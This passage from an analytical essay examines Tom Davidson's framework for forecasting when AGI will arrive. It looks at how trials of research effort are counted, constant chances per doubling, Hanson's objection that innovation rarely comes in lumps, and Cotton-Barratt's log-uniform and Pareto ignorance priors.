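The typical growth rate of 4.3% is also open to question. It is the lowest in the field-by-field table, and Davidson acknowledges that small fields may grow faster than research as a whole, which would justify a higher figure. Doubling the rate to 8.6% lowers the forecast from 7.9% to 5.1%, because AI research would then have been growing only slightly faster than usual and each year of it would contain fewer extra trials. Using half a virtual success instead of one has a similar effect, lowering the forecast to 5.8%.

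### The chance per doubling

At 4.3% growth, R doubles in about 16.5 years, so a doubling of AI research counts as 16.5 typical years however quickly it happens. The chance of AGI in the first doubling after 1956 was 16.5/(299 + 16.5), or about 5%. By 2020, R had doubled between nine and ten times without producing AGI, and the chance in the next doubling was 16.5/(299 + 159 + 16.5), or about 3.5%.

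Davidson puts the initial chance at about 6%, in a note on a calculation he describes as approximate. Multiplying 16.5 years by 1/300 gives 5.5%, which rounds to 6%. The formula gives a slightly lower 5.2% because it lowers the estimate after each failed year within the doubling.

The drop from 5% to 3.5% comes entirely from learning that earlier attempts failed, and it would also happen in a field where research productivity never declined. The growing difficulty of finding ideas affects the forecast only through the choice to count doublings of research effort rather than researcher-years.

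### Two other ways of counting research

Davidson rejected two other definitions of a trial based on researcher-years. The simpler one counts every researcher-year as one trial. Combined with his assumption about percentage gains, this definition would follow from Jones's equation only if φ were exactly 1, and he saw no evidence for that.

He adds that counting every researcher-year equally would be consistent with giving equal chances to equal absolute gains in technology. This justification also needs an exact value of φ, because it holds only if φ is 0, so that A rises in proportion to R. If m were 2, later researcher-years would add more to A than earlier ones, and each would have a higher chance of producing AGI.

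Davidson also objected that this definition concentrates almost all the probability of AGI within one or two factors of ten of research effort. With 11% growth and one virtual success, half the probability falls in a period of about 21 years. He thought such a forecast far too precise for someone who has little idea how hard AGI is.

Another problem is that the forecaster never becomes discouraged. When research grows exponentially, each year adds trials equal to a fixed fraction of all those so far, which offsets the evidence from past failures. With 11% growth, the estimated chance of AGI in the coming year would settle at about 10%. Davidson considered it unreasonable that the estimate would still be 10% after a thousand years of failure.

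Counting researcher-years equally doesn't always give higher forecasts, however. If we fix the chance of AGI over the first century of research and spread it evenly over researcher-years, most of it goes to the last few decades, when most of the research happens. The early decades get much lower chances than under the other definitions.

The second definition Davidson rejected counts each 1% increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year as a trial, and restarts the count every year. The number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, so a year with 10,000 researchers contains twice as many trials as a year with 100. This allows for diminishing returns to adding people within a year, but not from one year to the next. A field with a constant staff would have as many trials in its hundredth year as in its first. Davidson thought the resulting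 forecasts looked plausible but could not find a simple connection between this definition and Jones's equation.

In a field with a constant staff, the hundredth year adds about 1% to cumulative effort, so it contains one trial under the definition Davidson preferred. This can make the wait for AGI very long. In one scenario, where AI research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stops growing, he calculated a 41% chance that AGI would take more than 1.2 million years. He thought it convenient that the definition left so much room for AGI to be extremely hard, though the wait is partly so long because doublings accumulate slowly once a field stops growing.

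People often join a field because it is making progress, so a surge of new researchers is some evidence that the earlier research went well. Davidson acknowledges that none of his three definitions takes this into account. In all three, new researchers matter only because they add trials.

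## Does a record of gradual progress say when a threshold will be crossed?

The constant chance per doubling relies on step 3 of the argument, which assumes that equal percentage gains in AI technology are equally likely to produce AGI. Measurements of research productivity can't test this assumption, because forecasters expect the same measurements whether or not they accept it.

### Three forecasts from the same record

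Suppose a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of effort, its technology level is now 1 unit, and that level doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles, so the returns exponent is 1. Each researcher-year then adds a thousandth of a unit, which is a gain of 0.1% at the start, 0.05% at a level of 2 units and about 0.006% at 16 units. Research productivity halves each time the technology level doubles, so ideas are getting harder to find in the economists' sense.

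Three forecasters accept all of this but disagree about AGI:

- The fixed-level forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when technology reaches 32 units, five doublings away, and not before.
- The per-doubling forecaster gives each doubling a 5% chance.
- The per-unit forecaster gives each absolute unit of technology a 1% chance. The first doubling adds one unit, the second adds two, the third adds four, and so on.

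The table gives the chance of AGI in each doubling, assuming it has not arrived earlier.

| Doubling | Technology level | Fixed level | Equal chance per doubling | Equal chance per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 2 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 2nd | 2 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 3rd | 4 to 8 | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| 4th | 8 to 16 | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| 5th | 16 to 32 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| 6th | 32 to 64 | – | 5% | 28% |
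| 7th | 64 to 128 | – | 5% | 47% |
| 8th | 128 to 256 | – | 5% | 72% |

An economist who measured research productivity in this field perfectly, for any length of time, still could not tell which of the three forecasters was right, because all three expect productivity to halve on the same schedule.

The absence of AGI is at first only very weak evidence about which forecaster is right. The fixed-level forecaster was certain that four doublings would pass without AGI, the per-doubling forecaster gave this an 81% chance, and the per-unit forecaster gave it 86%. An observer who started out undecided between them would still be close to undecided. Yet they put the chance of AGI during the fifth doubling at 100%, 5% and 15% respectively.

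After eight doublings without AGI, the fixed-level forecaster is wrong, and the per-unit forecaster had given this outcome only an 8% chance. But each can keep their theory by changing one number. The fixed level could be 512 units instead of 32. The chance per unit could be 0.01% instead of 1%, which would have made eight doublings without AGI 97% likely. A long run of failures is therefore better evidence of how hard AGI is than of whether the chance per unit is constant.

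### Why percentage gains?

Davidson gives two reasons for preferring to assume that each percentage gain in technology, rather than each absolute gain, brings an equal chance of AGI. One is his impression that the number of impressive breakthroughs per 1% rise in technology has not increased. He notes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially since about 1950, while neither productivity growth nor the flow of life-changing discoveries seems to have sped up.

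This claim could be tested. Judges who had not seen the technology measure could list and date a field's breakthroughs, and a researcher could count how many fell in each doubling of the measure. If breakthroughs came at a constant rate per absolute unit, the tenth doubling would contain 512 times as many as the first. Even a crude list should be enough to rule that out. Smaller departures would be much harder to detect. If the number of breakthroughs rose by 15% with each doubling, the tenth would contain about three and a half times as many as the first, and disagreements about what counts as a breakthrough could easily hide the difference.

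The test also requires a scale on which equal percentage gains represent equal improvements. Chess ratings don't meet this requirement, because their zero point is arbitrary. A player who improves from 1,000 to 1,100 has gained 10% and should score about 64% against opponents at their old rating. A player who improves from 2,000 to 2,200 has also gained 10%, but should score about 76%. There is no agreed scale for the overall level of AI technology, so it isn't clear which gains in AI would count as equal under the claim.

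The evidence about discoveries might support a constant chance per doubling without any measure of technology levels or research productivity. If life-changing discoveries kept arriving at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew exponentially, each doubling of research effort produced roughly the same number of them. However, a steady supply of breakthroughs doesn't mean each is equally likely to be the one that completes AGI. The fixed-level forecaster could also expect breakthroughs at a steady rate, with AGI impossible until the last one needed.

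Davidson's other reason is that we are uncertain by several factors of ten about how far technology must advance to reach AGI. This is a claim about what forecasters don't know, so the history of technology can't refute it. Such wide uncertainty does count against the per-unit forecaster above, who puts 78% of the probability between the fifth and eighth doublings, a range of only a factor of 16. Whether ignorance alone can justify a constant chance is a separate question.

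### Are the attempts independent?

A Bernoulli trial is an attempt that either succeeds or fails. In a series of such trials, like tosses of a bent coin, every trial has the same chance of success and earlier results don't affect later ones. A natural objection to Davidson's framework is that research doesn't work this way, because researchers build on earlier results. Each attempt starts from a different place, and the earliest attempts can't succeed because too many of the necessary parts don't exist yet.

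The electric light bulb illustrates the objection. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making one, however many of them tried. Humphry Davy made metal glow with an electric current in the early 1800s, but developing a cheap, long-lasting bulb took most of the century. Part of this history does look like a series of coin tosses. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres in its search for a better filament, and nobody could tell beforehand which would work. By that time, though, inventors already had usable vacuum pumps and sources of current. A model of independent trials can therefore fit the search for one missing part without fitting the whole project.

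Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He offers three replies, and discusses the objection at greater length in his response to a review of his report by the academics Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

One reply is to start counting trials later. A forecaster who thinks AI researchers had no chance in their first ten years can start in 1966 instead of 1956. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain first became affordable. With researcher-year trials, the 2000 start raised his central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 10% and his high forecast from 15% to 25%. The forecasts rise because a later start leaves out the early failures. If nobody could have built AGI in 1970, its absence then is no reason to think it especially hard.

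He concedes that this doesn't fully answer the objection. The chance of success would not jump from zero on a particular date, and the need to complete several stages could keep affecting that chance long afterwards.

Another reply is that the forecasts don't require anyone to believe in trials. The framework gives a probability to each possible amount of effort that AGI might take, and a forecaster could adopt those probabilities directly. With calendar-year trials, one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the probability that AGI arrives in year n is approximately:

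299 / (299 + n)²

As seen from the start of research, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year starts at about 1 in 300 and falls to a quarter of that by year 299, partly because AGI may already have arrived. Davidson then asks how much a differently shaped curve would change the forecast for 2036. If the forecaster were certain that the yearly chance was 1 in 300, and so didn't revise it after failures, the forecast would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. He expects other reasonable curves to change it by less than a factor of two, if they keep the same view of AGI's initial difficulty, a similar response to failure and the same growth in research. But he says this argument is not conclusive, and he lists about a dozen types of curve that he has not tried.

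This defense of the forecast's size gives up the claim that trials describe how research works. It also excludes any curve on which AGI is unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. That is fair for someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and has no grounds for singling out those years. A person who had watched AI develop might have such grounds, and the range of reasonable curves would then be much wider.

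### Several goals instead of one

Davidson's remaining reply is a model in which AGI requires meeting several independent goals. Many definitions of AGI are in effect lists of such goals, which might be programs that can drive, teach and do consulting work, or separate breakthroughs in memory, planning and learning from few examples. Each goal has its own series of trials and its own unknown difficulty, so the chance of meeting them all by some date is the product of the separate chances.

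If AGI requires meeting two goals, each with a 1 in 100 chance in its first year, then after a century researchers have about a 50% chance of having met each one, and so about a 25% chance of having met both. A single goal with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 also gives 25% after a century. With two goals, however, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 10,000, and the total chance by the fiftieth year is 11%, compared with 14% for the single goal. The two-goal model catches up over the second half of the century, which is why its calendar-year forecast for 2036 is higher, at 5.4%.

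That 5.4% is an average over two cases. Given 64 years without AGI, the model implies a 56% chance that only one goal remained in 2020 and a 44% chance that both did. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 8.9% if one remained and 0.8% if both did, a difference of about eleven times. Finding out how many remained would require looking at what AI systems could do, because the number of researchers and a century of data on chips and crops would not settle it.

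Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, with at most one step per trial. This keeps the chance of AGI low for longer. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the single-goal model after about fifty years, and the two then stay within a factor of about two. They stay close because the simulation also includes no information about how many steps remain, and after fifty years there might be only one.

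In an appendix, he shows how much the forecast falls if several goals remain. He applies Laplace's rule to each one separately, assuming that researchers had pursued it without success for the 64 years to 2020. Each goal then has a 20% chance of success by 2036, and he multiplies these chances to get the chance of achieving them all.

| Goals still unmet in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
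| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

These figures show how quickly a short list of unsolved problems can reduce the chance of success in the near term. The effect is weaker over a century, because there is more time to solve even hard problems. The figures are not his forecasts for AGI, since they start from a 50% first-trial probability, which he rejects elsewhere as far too high.

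The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the goals are independent. A field that began with three goals and has met none has the same 0.8% chance as a field that began with a thousand and has met 997. In the model, those 997 successes are no evidence that the last three goals will be easy, which is hard to believe. Davidson calls the assumption "fairly unrealistic". If the remaining goals were so closely related that solving one solved them all, the chance would be 20% however many were left. With three goals left, a realistic figure would probably lie between 0.8% and 20%, depending on how much the problems have in common and whether a new method could change how hard they are.

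A forecaster could also use the same model to justify great pessimism, by assuming that AGI requires a hundred independent achievements and that the chance of completing them all within a century is negligible. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in these assumptions, but he allows for the possibility by raising the probability he assigns to AGI being impossible.

### Does innovation come in lumps?

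The economist Robin Hanson, who also reviewed Davidson's report, objects to constant chances for a different reason. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019, he said that innovation is rarely "lumpy" and that most of it consists of many small improvements, with a few larger ones now and then. He recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps in performance were a small part of the total improvement. He added that big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them work, which smooths progress further.

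Lumpiness affects how widely the possible arrival dates spread around the average. Suppose AGI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance next year is 1 in 200, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is also about 200 years. If AGI instead requires 100 small advances, one after another, each taking two years on average, the standard deviation falls to about 20 years. The average is still 200 years, but AGI has practically no chance of arriving in the next five. Hanson therefore told AI Impacts that converting a long average wait into a constant chance per year would make early arrival seem too likely.

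This calculation assumes that we know how many advances AGI needs and how long they usually take. Hanson acknowledged that someone with no idea how close AGI was would still have to treat its arrival as fairly random. But he thought that experienced AI researchers could tell roughly how close the field was, and that in 2019 it was still far from AGI. He expected AGI to take at least another century. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so his estimate of the distance is out of date, but his point about lumps doesn't depend on it.

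Hanson's evidence for smooth progress is partly indirect, because some of it comes from citations of academic papers. He said that in every field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. But a method that made AI systems ten times as capable might not receive ten times as many citations as an ordinary improvement. Hanson said he would reconsider if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

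Small improvements can also add up to a sudden change in what a system can do. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a program that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone tracking errors per step would see steady improvement, even as the program went quickly from useless to reliable on the whole task. So even if Hanson is right about how innovations arrive, useful abilities may appear abruptly.

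If progress towards AGI is smooth, a constant chance per doubling of research effort can only reflect a forecaster's ignorance of how much progress is still needed. Research itself would involve little randomness, and a forecaster who learned anything about the remaining progress should quickly replace the constant chance. If the last step is a large, unpredictable breakthrough, the constant chance could describe research itself, at least near the end. A record of steady gains would then be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because it wouldn't include anything like that breakthrough.

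### Drawing a line on a smooth scale

AGI may arrive gradually, as mechanized farming did, rather than on a single day. Hanson described intelligence to AI Impacts as a collection of many tools, most of them not fully general, and suggested measuring AI progress by tracking the automation of American jobs. Davidson's definition of AGI is compatible with this view, since a collection of narrow systems could qualify. Programs might match people at translation in one year, at bookkeeping in another and at running a laboratory much later.

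We can draw a sharp line on a smooth scale. A child grows gradually, but there is still a first day when the child is tall enough for a fairground ride. Similarly, someone could define AGI as programs that can do 95% of cognitive tasks for no more than a human would cost. Reaching AGI would then mean crossing a threshold, even though nothing special happened at that point.

This lets us treat crossing the threshold as an event, but it doesn't give us a reason to assign that event a constant chance. To forecast when a child will reach a required height, people would measure the child, look up the requirement and estimate the rate of growth, much as Davidson would for transistor counts. They wouldn't give each additional centimetre an equal chance of being the one that reaches the required height.

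Research productivity data become much more useful when the threshold is a known line. Suppose programs can't yet do 40% of cognitive tasks, and that this share halves each time AI technology doubles. The technology level then has to rise 8-fold to reach the 95% line and 40-fold to reach a stricter 99% line. How much research the stricter line takes depends on the returns exponent. If the exponent is 5, cumulative research effort only has to roughly double. If it is 1, effort has to rise 40-fold, and if it is one third, 64,000-fold. The exponent made no difference to the forecast when each doubling of effort had a constant chance of producing AGI.

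Where people draw the line matters too, because with an exponent of 1, the 99% line takes five times as much total research as the 95% line. "Virtually any cognitive task" could mean either. Davidson admits that his framework may not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, because its inputs are subjective judgements about broad categories of technology. This can make forecasts inconsistent. Any collection of programs that passes the 99% line has also passed the 95% line, so if a forecaster gives both events a 5% chance in every doubling, they must always happen together. Otherwise the 95% line would tend to come sooner. The forecaster should therefore give the stricter definition a lower chance, but someone who knows nothing about AI systems can't work out how much lower.

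Gradual progress would also give people warning. Davidson uses the example of a large civilization on Mars, which nobody could build without years of visible preparation. Giving next year the same chance as every other year would be silly when there are no rockets, habitats or settlers. For events like this, he suggests forecasting when the first unmistakable signs will appear rather than the event itself. If AGI arrives gradually, the same advice applies. A forecaster might give a constant chance to the first clear signs appearing, then measure progress once they have.

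Both methods require someone to know roughly where the threshold falls on the scale of technology. If nobody does, forecasters can still use data on research productivity to estimate how much research it would take to reach 10 or 1,000 times the present level of technology, provided the past trend continues. They then need other evidence to judge how likely AGI is at each of those levels.

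## Could ignorance about difficulty justify a constant chance instead?

People who have no idea how much research AGI will take can still assign probabilities to the possible amounts. If they are uncertain enough, they may give each doubling of effort a similar chance of reaching AGI, without any data on how hard ideas are to find. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this approach in a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to help people choose which hard problems to work on. His examples included fusion power and machine superintelligence. He contrasted these with giving every child a laptop, which would also be hard but would have a fairly predictable cost.

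### A fixed difficulty that nobody knows

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it completely, and that any less effort doesn't solve it at all. This resembles the fixed-level forecaster's belief that AGI would arrive at exactly 32 units of technology, but here the threshold is an amount of effort and nobody knows where it lies. The model involves no luck, so its probabilities come entirely from not knowing the difficulty. Similarly, someone feeling along a dark wall for a light switch can give each metre of wall a chance of holding the switch, even though the switch is in a fixed place.

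He also offers a test of whether people are uncertain enough for the argument to apply. They pass if, for every amount of effort X, they put at most a 30% chance on the difficulty lying between X and 10X. A builder who expects a bridge to take between 200 and 500 worker-years fails, but a physicist who can't say whether fusion power needs ten thousand more researcher-years or a hundred million may well pass. The 30% threshold is adjustable, and lowering it makes the test stricter.

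Someone could pass the test without giving every doubling a similar chance, for example by putting 25% on each of four exact amounts (1,000, 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion researcher-years) and nothing on the amounts between them. Cotton-Barratt therefore adds that if people are deeply uncertain, their beliefs should form a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, probably with a single peak, unless they have distinct ideas about how the work might get done. A wide, smooth curve is nearly flat over any short stretch, so he proposes treating it as flat.

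A constant chance per doubling is a rough approximation, reasonable near the middle of the range of plausible difficulties but not at the edges. With a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1 million researcher-years and just wide enough to pass the 30% test, a doubling near the centre gets about a 9% chance. The chance falls to between 5% and 6% for a doubling near 50,000 or 20 million researcher-years, and to little more than 1% for one near 2,500 or 400 million.

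### From a thousand to a billion researcher-years

A curve can't stay flat forever, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Cotton-Barratt cuts it off at a lower and an upper limit, which makes it a log-uniform prior, one that gives every doubling between the limits the same probability. With limits x and y, the chance of success before effort reaches z is:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will take somewhere between 1,000 and 1 billion researcher-years. That is a millionfold range, or about 20 doublings, so each doubling has a 5% chance. The range also contains six tenfold stretches with about 17% each, so the forecaster passes the test comfortably. (A log-uniform prior passes whenever the upper limit is more than about 2,200 times the lower one.)

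Now suppose the field reaches 1 million researcher-years without building AGI. Ten of the twenty doublings have failed, and the ten that remain must share all the probability. The next doubling therefore has a 10% chance. After fifteen failures the next doubling has a 20% chance, and after nineteen it is certain to succeed. The general formula for the next doubling, after z researcher-years of failure, is:

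ln 2 / ln(y/z)

The lower limit no longer affects the forecast, because it only described how easy AGI might have been. The upper limit matters more and more. Each failed doubling makes this forecaster more hopeful about the next, just as a passenger who is sure that a bus will come by noon is more hopeful about the next minute at 11:50 than at 11:00.

### Three meanings of a constant chance

"The same chance for every doubling" can mean at least three things:

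- Before research begins, every doubling up to some limit is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. This is the log-uniform prior.
- Every doubling has the same known chance of success, provided that all the earlier ones have failed.
- Every doubling has the same chance, but nobody knows what it is, so each failure lowers the estimate. This is Davidson's assumption.

The table compares them for a forecaster who gives the first doubling a 5% chance. "From the start" means the chance, judged before any research, that AGI arrives in that doubling. "After failure" means the chance once all earlier doublings have failed. The last two columns use Davidson's method with one virtual success and treat each doubling as a single trial.

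| Doubling | Log-uniform: from the start | Log-uniform: after failure | Known 5%: from the start | Known 5%: after failure | Unknown chance: from the start | Unknown chance: after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 11th | 5% | 10% | 3.0% | 5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 16th | 5% | 20% | 2.3% | 5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 20th | 5% | 100% | 1.9% | 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

The choice hardly matters over a doubling or two. If the chance starts at 5% and the first doubling doesn't produce AGI, the chance for the next is 5.3% with the log-uniform prior, 5% with a known constant chance and 4.8% with an unknown one. But on Davidson's estimate of 11% annual growth, AI research effort had doubled between nine and ten times by 2020, and the same growth would add about 2.4 doublings by the end of 2036. Starting from 5% in 1956, the chance of AGI in those 2.4 doublings would be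 about 23% with the log-uniform prior, 12% with a known chance and 8% with an unknown one.

Step 4 of the argument from harder ideas is about the chance of AGI in each doubling, given that AGI has not yet arrived. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform prior gives each doubling the same chance only when judged from the start, so it doesn't quite support that step, though it nearly does while the upper limit is still many doublings away.

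### What if we can't name any limits?

Someone might be too ignorant to name even an upper limit. Cotton-Barratt argues that such a person has no information about the scale of the problem, so their beliefs should look the same at every scale. The chance of getting through a tenfold increase in effort without success should then be the same whether the increase starts from 1,000 researcher-years or from 1 million. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases in a row, so the chance of getting through it is the square of the chance for one. These requirements lead to a simple formula for the probability that effort rises by a factor of c without success:

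c^(−α)

This is a Pareto distribution, and the positive number α controls how quickly the probability of failure shrinks. Every doubling has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), no matter how much effort has already failed. A known 5% chance per doubling is therefore a Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.074.

Such a forecaster must expect AGI to take a very long time, or at least not be surprised if it does. The probability of failure is still 60% after a thousandfold increase in effort (about ten doublings), and success becomes as likely as failure only after a 12,000-fold increase. After a millionfold increase, the probability of failure is 36%, whereas the forecaster with the log-uniform prior was certain of success by then.

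Scale-free ignorance implies that the chance per doubling is constant, but not how large it is. With an α of 1, every doubling would have a 50% chance of reaching AGI instead of 5%. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from ignorance alone, and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.

Before Cotton-Barratt's essay, *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposed a Pareto distribution for AGI forecasts and justified it partly with Laplace's rule. If every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then under this rule the chance of success in the next doubling of effort approaches 50% after a long run of failures. The same thing happens in the researcher-year forecast that Davidson rejected. There, the chance of AGI in the coming year never fell below about 10%, which is equivalent to 50% per doubling when effort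 grows by 11% a year.

In that model, every researcher-year has the same chance of reaching AGI, so research never becomes less productive. The forecaster still ends up with a constant chance per doubling, because each failed researcher-year lowers their estimate of the chance per researcher-year.

Davidson objects that scale-free beliefs are unreasonable near the start of a project. Such beliefs imply that AI researchers were as likely to succeed in their second year, after one year of failure, as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. But people knew before 1956 that ambitious research rarely succeeds within a couple of years. Davidson accepts scale-free beliefs once a project has failed for much longer than anyone first expected, because by then the failures are the main reason for doubt.

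A Pareto distribution also gives some chance of success in the next minute, even when people can see that the solution isn't that close. Fallenstein and Mennen avoided this problem by forecasting an earlier event. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, they predicted when researchers would have a clear idea of how much progress remained before AGI. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

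### When we know something about the problem

A forecaster who knows how the work has to be done should use that knowledge, even if it makes the chance of success differ greatly between doublings. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines in a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, but raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because $2 million couldn't pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did have an appreciable chance. He called the assumption of equal chances "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can abandon when they understand the structure of the problem.

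His 2014 essay describes two other exceptions. A project might combine a mystery with a routine task that is bound to take 1,000 units of effort, so the whole project can't take less than that. Or people might know a slow but reliable method that would take 100,000 units, and wonder whether there is a faster one. They should then put a lot of probability near 100,000 units and spread some over smaller amounts.

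Failed attempts can also teach people more than that they failed, such as whether they have any ideas left to try. In the discussion under the 2022 post, one commenter imagined a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem of unknown difficulty, and said the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably more than 1%. Another replied that a student who had tried every tool they knew, and couldn't learn new ones, might reasonably put it lower.

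For AGI, this limits who can use the argument. It suits Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who has heard almost nothing about AI since 1956. But someone who has followed what AI systems can do may have good reason to put more than 30% probability on a particular tenfold range, and would then fail Cotton-Barratt's test.

### Where do the limits come from?

The log-uniform prior gives precise answers only because the forecaster has chosen limits. After 1 million researcher-years of failure, the chance for the next doubling is 30% if the upper limit is 10 million, 10% if it is 1 billion, and 5% if it is 1 trillion. Even a forecaster who claims to know almost nothing has to know which limit to use.

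In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt replied that the logarithm keeps such errors small. Raising the limit a thousandfold, from 1 billion to 1 trillion, only halves the chance. He thought the choice could rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten, provided that the problem is solvable and might turn out to be easy. That is accurate enough for comparing causes whose importance differs by factors of thousands, but in an AGI forecast it could mean the difference between 3% and 30%. The choice also matters more when the effort already spent is close to the limit. After 500 million researcher-years, raising the limit from 1 billion to 1 trillion lowers the chance for the next doubling from 100% to 9%.

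He also gives a method that doesn't assume a point of guaranteed success. The forecaster estimates the probability of success by the time effort reaches some multiple of its present level, then spreads that probability evenly over the doublings in between. A 50% chance of success within a thousandfold increase gives 5% per doubling, and a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase gives 10%. This method allows for the problem being harder than that, or impossible, but the chance per doubling now comes directly from the forecaster's judgement.

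Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior only for people who have grounds for an upper limit, because an arbitrary limit makes the chance arbitrary. In one of his models, he uses this prior for the computing power needed to develop AGI. The lower limit is roughly the computation a human brain performs in two weeks, and the upper limit is the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. He estimates that these limits are 20 factors of ten apart, so each factor of ten gets a 5% chance.

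Davidson then reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than the upper limit, which lowers the 5% to 4%. By 2020, the largest AI training run had already passed the lower limit by 2.7 factors of ten without producing AGI, and spreading the probability assigned to that range over the rest raises the figure to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 15% if the largest run by that time costs $100 million, and 29% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson calls the biological comparisons highly speculative. They also depend on estimates of how much brains and evolution compute, so they are far from assuming pure ignorance.

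### Ignorant about what?

Being ignorant about one quantity doesn't make us ignorant in the same way about everything we can calculate from it. Suppose again that AGI needs between 1,000 and 1 billion researcher-years. Forecasters could each claim to treat all the possibilities alike and still disagree about the chance that it needs fewer than 1 million. Spreading belief evenly over doublings gives 50%. Spreading it evenly over researcher-years gives 0.1%, because almost all the researcher-years in the range come after the first million. If technology advances with the square root of effort, spreading belief evenly over levels of technology gives 3%.

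Davidson ran into a version of this problem with Laplace's rule, whose forecasts changed with the length of a trial. Writing his report made him more suspicious of priors chosen for their simplicity or symmetry, and he prefers to base priors on comparisons with other cases.

Cotton-Barratt's 30% test partly answers this. Someone who spreads belief evenly over researcher-years is 90% sure that the difficulty lies between 100 million and 1 billion, which is strange for someone who claims not to know the order of magnitude. Spreading belief evenly over the square root of researcher-years puts 68% in the same range. Both priors fail the test, and the log-uniform prior passes. But the argument then starts from a particular fact about the forecaster, who can't name the order of magnitude and has no reason to favour one part of the range, rather than from knowing nothing. Many people are in that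 position about hard research problems, and for them the logarithmic scale is a natural choice.

The word "similar" still allows large differences. The discussion under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* replaces the log-uniform assumption with a looser one, that the probability changes by no more than a factor of about 1.5 from one doubling to the next in the main part of the distribution. A chance that grew by a factor of 1.5 with every doubling would meet this condition, yet it would be about 58 times as large after ten doublings.

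### What data on research productivity can add

None of these calculations uses research productivity. With the log-uniform prior from 1,000 to 1 billion, the first researcher-year after the lower limit has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing AGI. After a million researcher-years of failure, the next one has a chance of about 1 in 7 million. The chance per researcher-year falls even if ideas aren't getting harder to find and researchers are as productive as before, because the prior gives each doubling of total effort the same probability and later doublings contain more researcher-years.

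The findings of Bloom and colleagues don't support a forecast based on ignorance about how much effort AGI requires, because the reasoning would be no stronger or weaker in a field where ideas got easier to find every year.

The data do matter to a forecaster whose ignorance is about what level of technology AGI requires. This is closer to Davidson's position, since he defends step 3 partly by appealing to such ignorance. The forecaster gives each doubling of technology an equal chance of reaching AGI, then converts these into chances for research effort. As in Davidson's derivation, each doubling of effort gets an equal chance if φ is below 1, while each researcher-year gets an equal chance if φ is exactly 1. Evidence that research productivity falls is therefore a reason to assign equal chances to doublings of effort rather than to researcher-years, but the assumption of equal chances still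 comes from ignorance.

The steepness of the fall can also matter if the forecaster puts limits on the technology level AGI might require. Suppose AGI becomes achievable somewhere within the next ten doublings of technology, with an equal chance for each. If the returns exponent is 5, two doublings of research effort cover the whole range, and each has a 50% chance as seen from the start. If the exponent is one third, covering the range takes 30 doublings of effort, and each has a chance of just over 3%. To use the data this way, a forecaster would need a scale for the overall level of AI technology and some grounds for saying where on it AGI might lie.

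## Can a record of many solved problems tell us about one unsolved problem?

A forecaster who knows little about one problem may know a lot about others in the same field, including how much work researchers did before solving them. Using that knowledge is the most direct way to get from falling research productivity to the chance of a single breakthrough. Both could follow from the fact that a field's problems vary enormously in difficulty and researchers tend to solve the easy ones first.

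Suppose a field has 200 problems whose difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that researchers solve ten in each of 20 doublings of cumulative effort. The first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years, or 100 per solution, and the tenth takes 512,000, or 51,200 per solution. Research productivity, measured in solutions per researcher-year, has fallen to 1/512 of its original level.

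If we pick one of the 200 problems at random before the work begins, it has a 5% chance of being solved in each doubling, because ten of the 200 are solved each time. This 5% is a proportion, like the chance of drawing an ace from a pack, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance about how hard the chosen problem is.

As with the log-uniform prior, each doubling has the same 5% chance of success only when judged from the start. After ten doublings have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 10%. The chance would stay at 5% after every failure only if researchers solved 5% of the remaining problems in each doubling, which means ten in the first doubling but only six in the eleventh.

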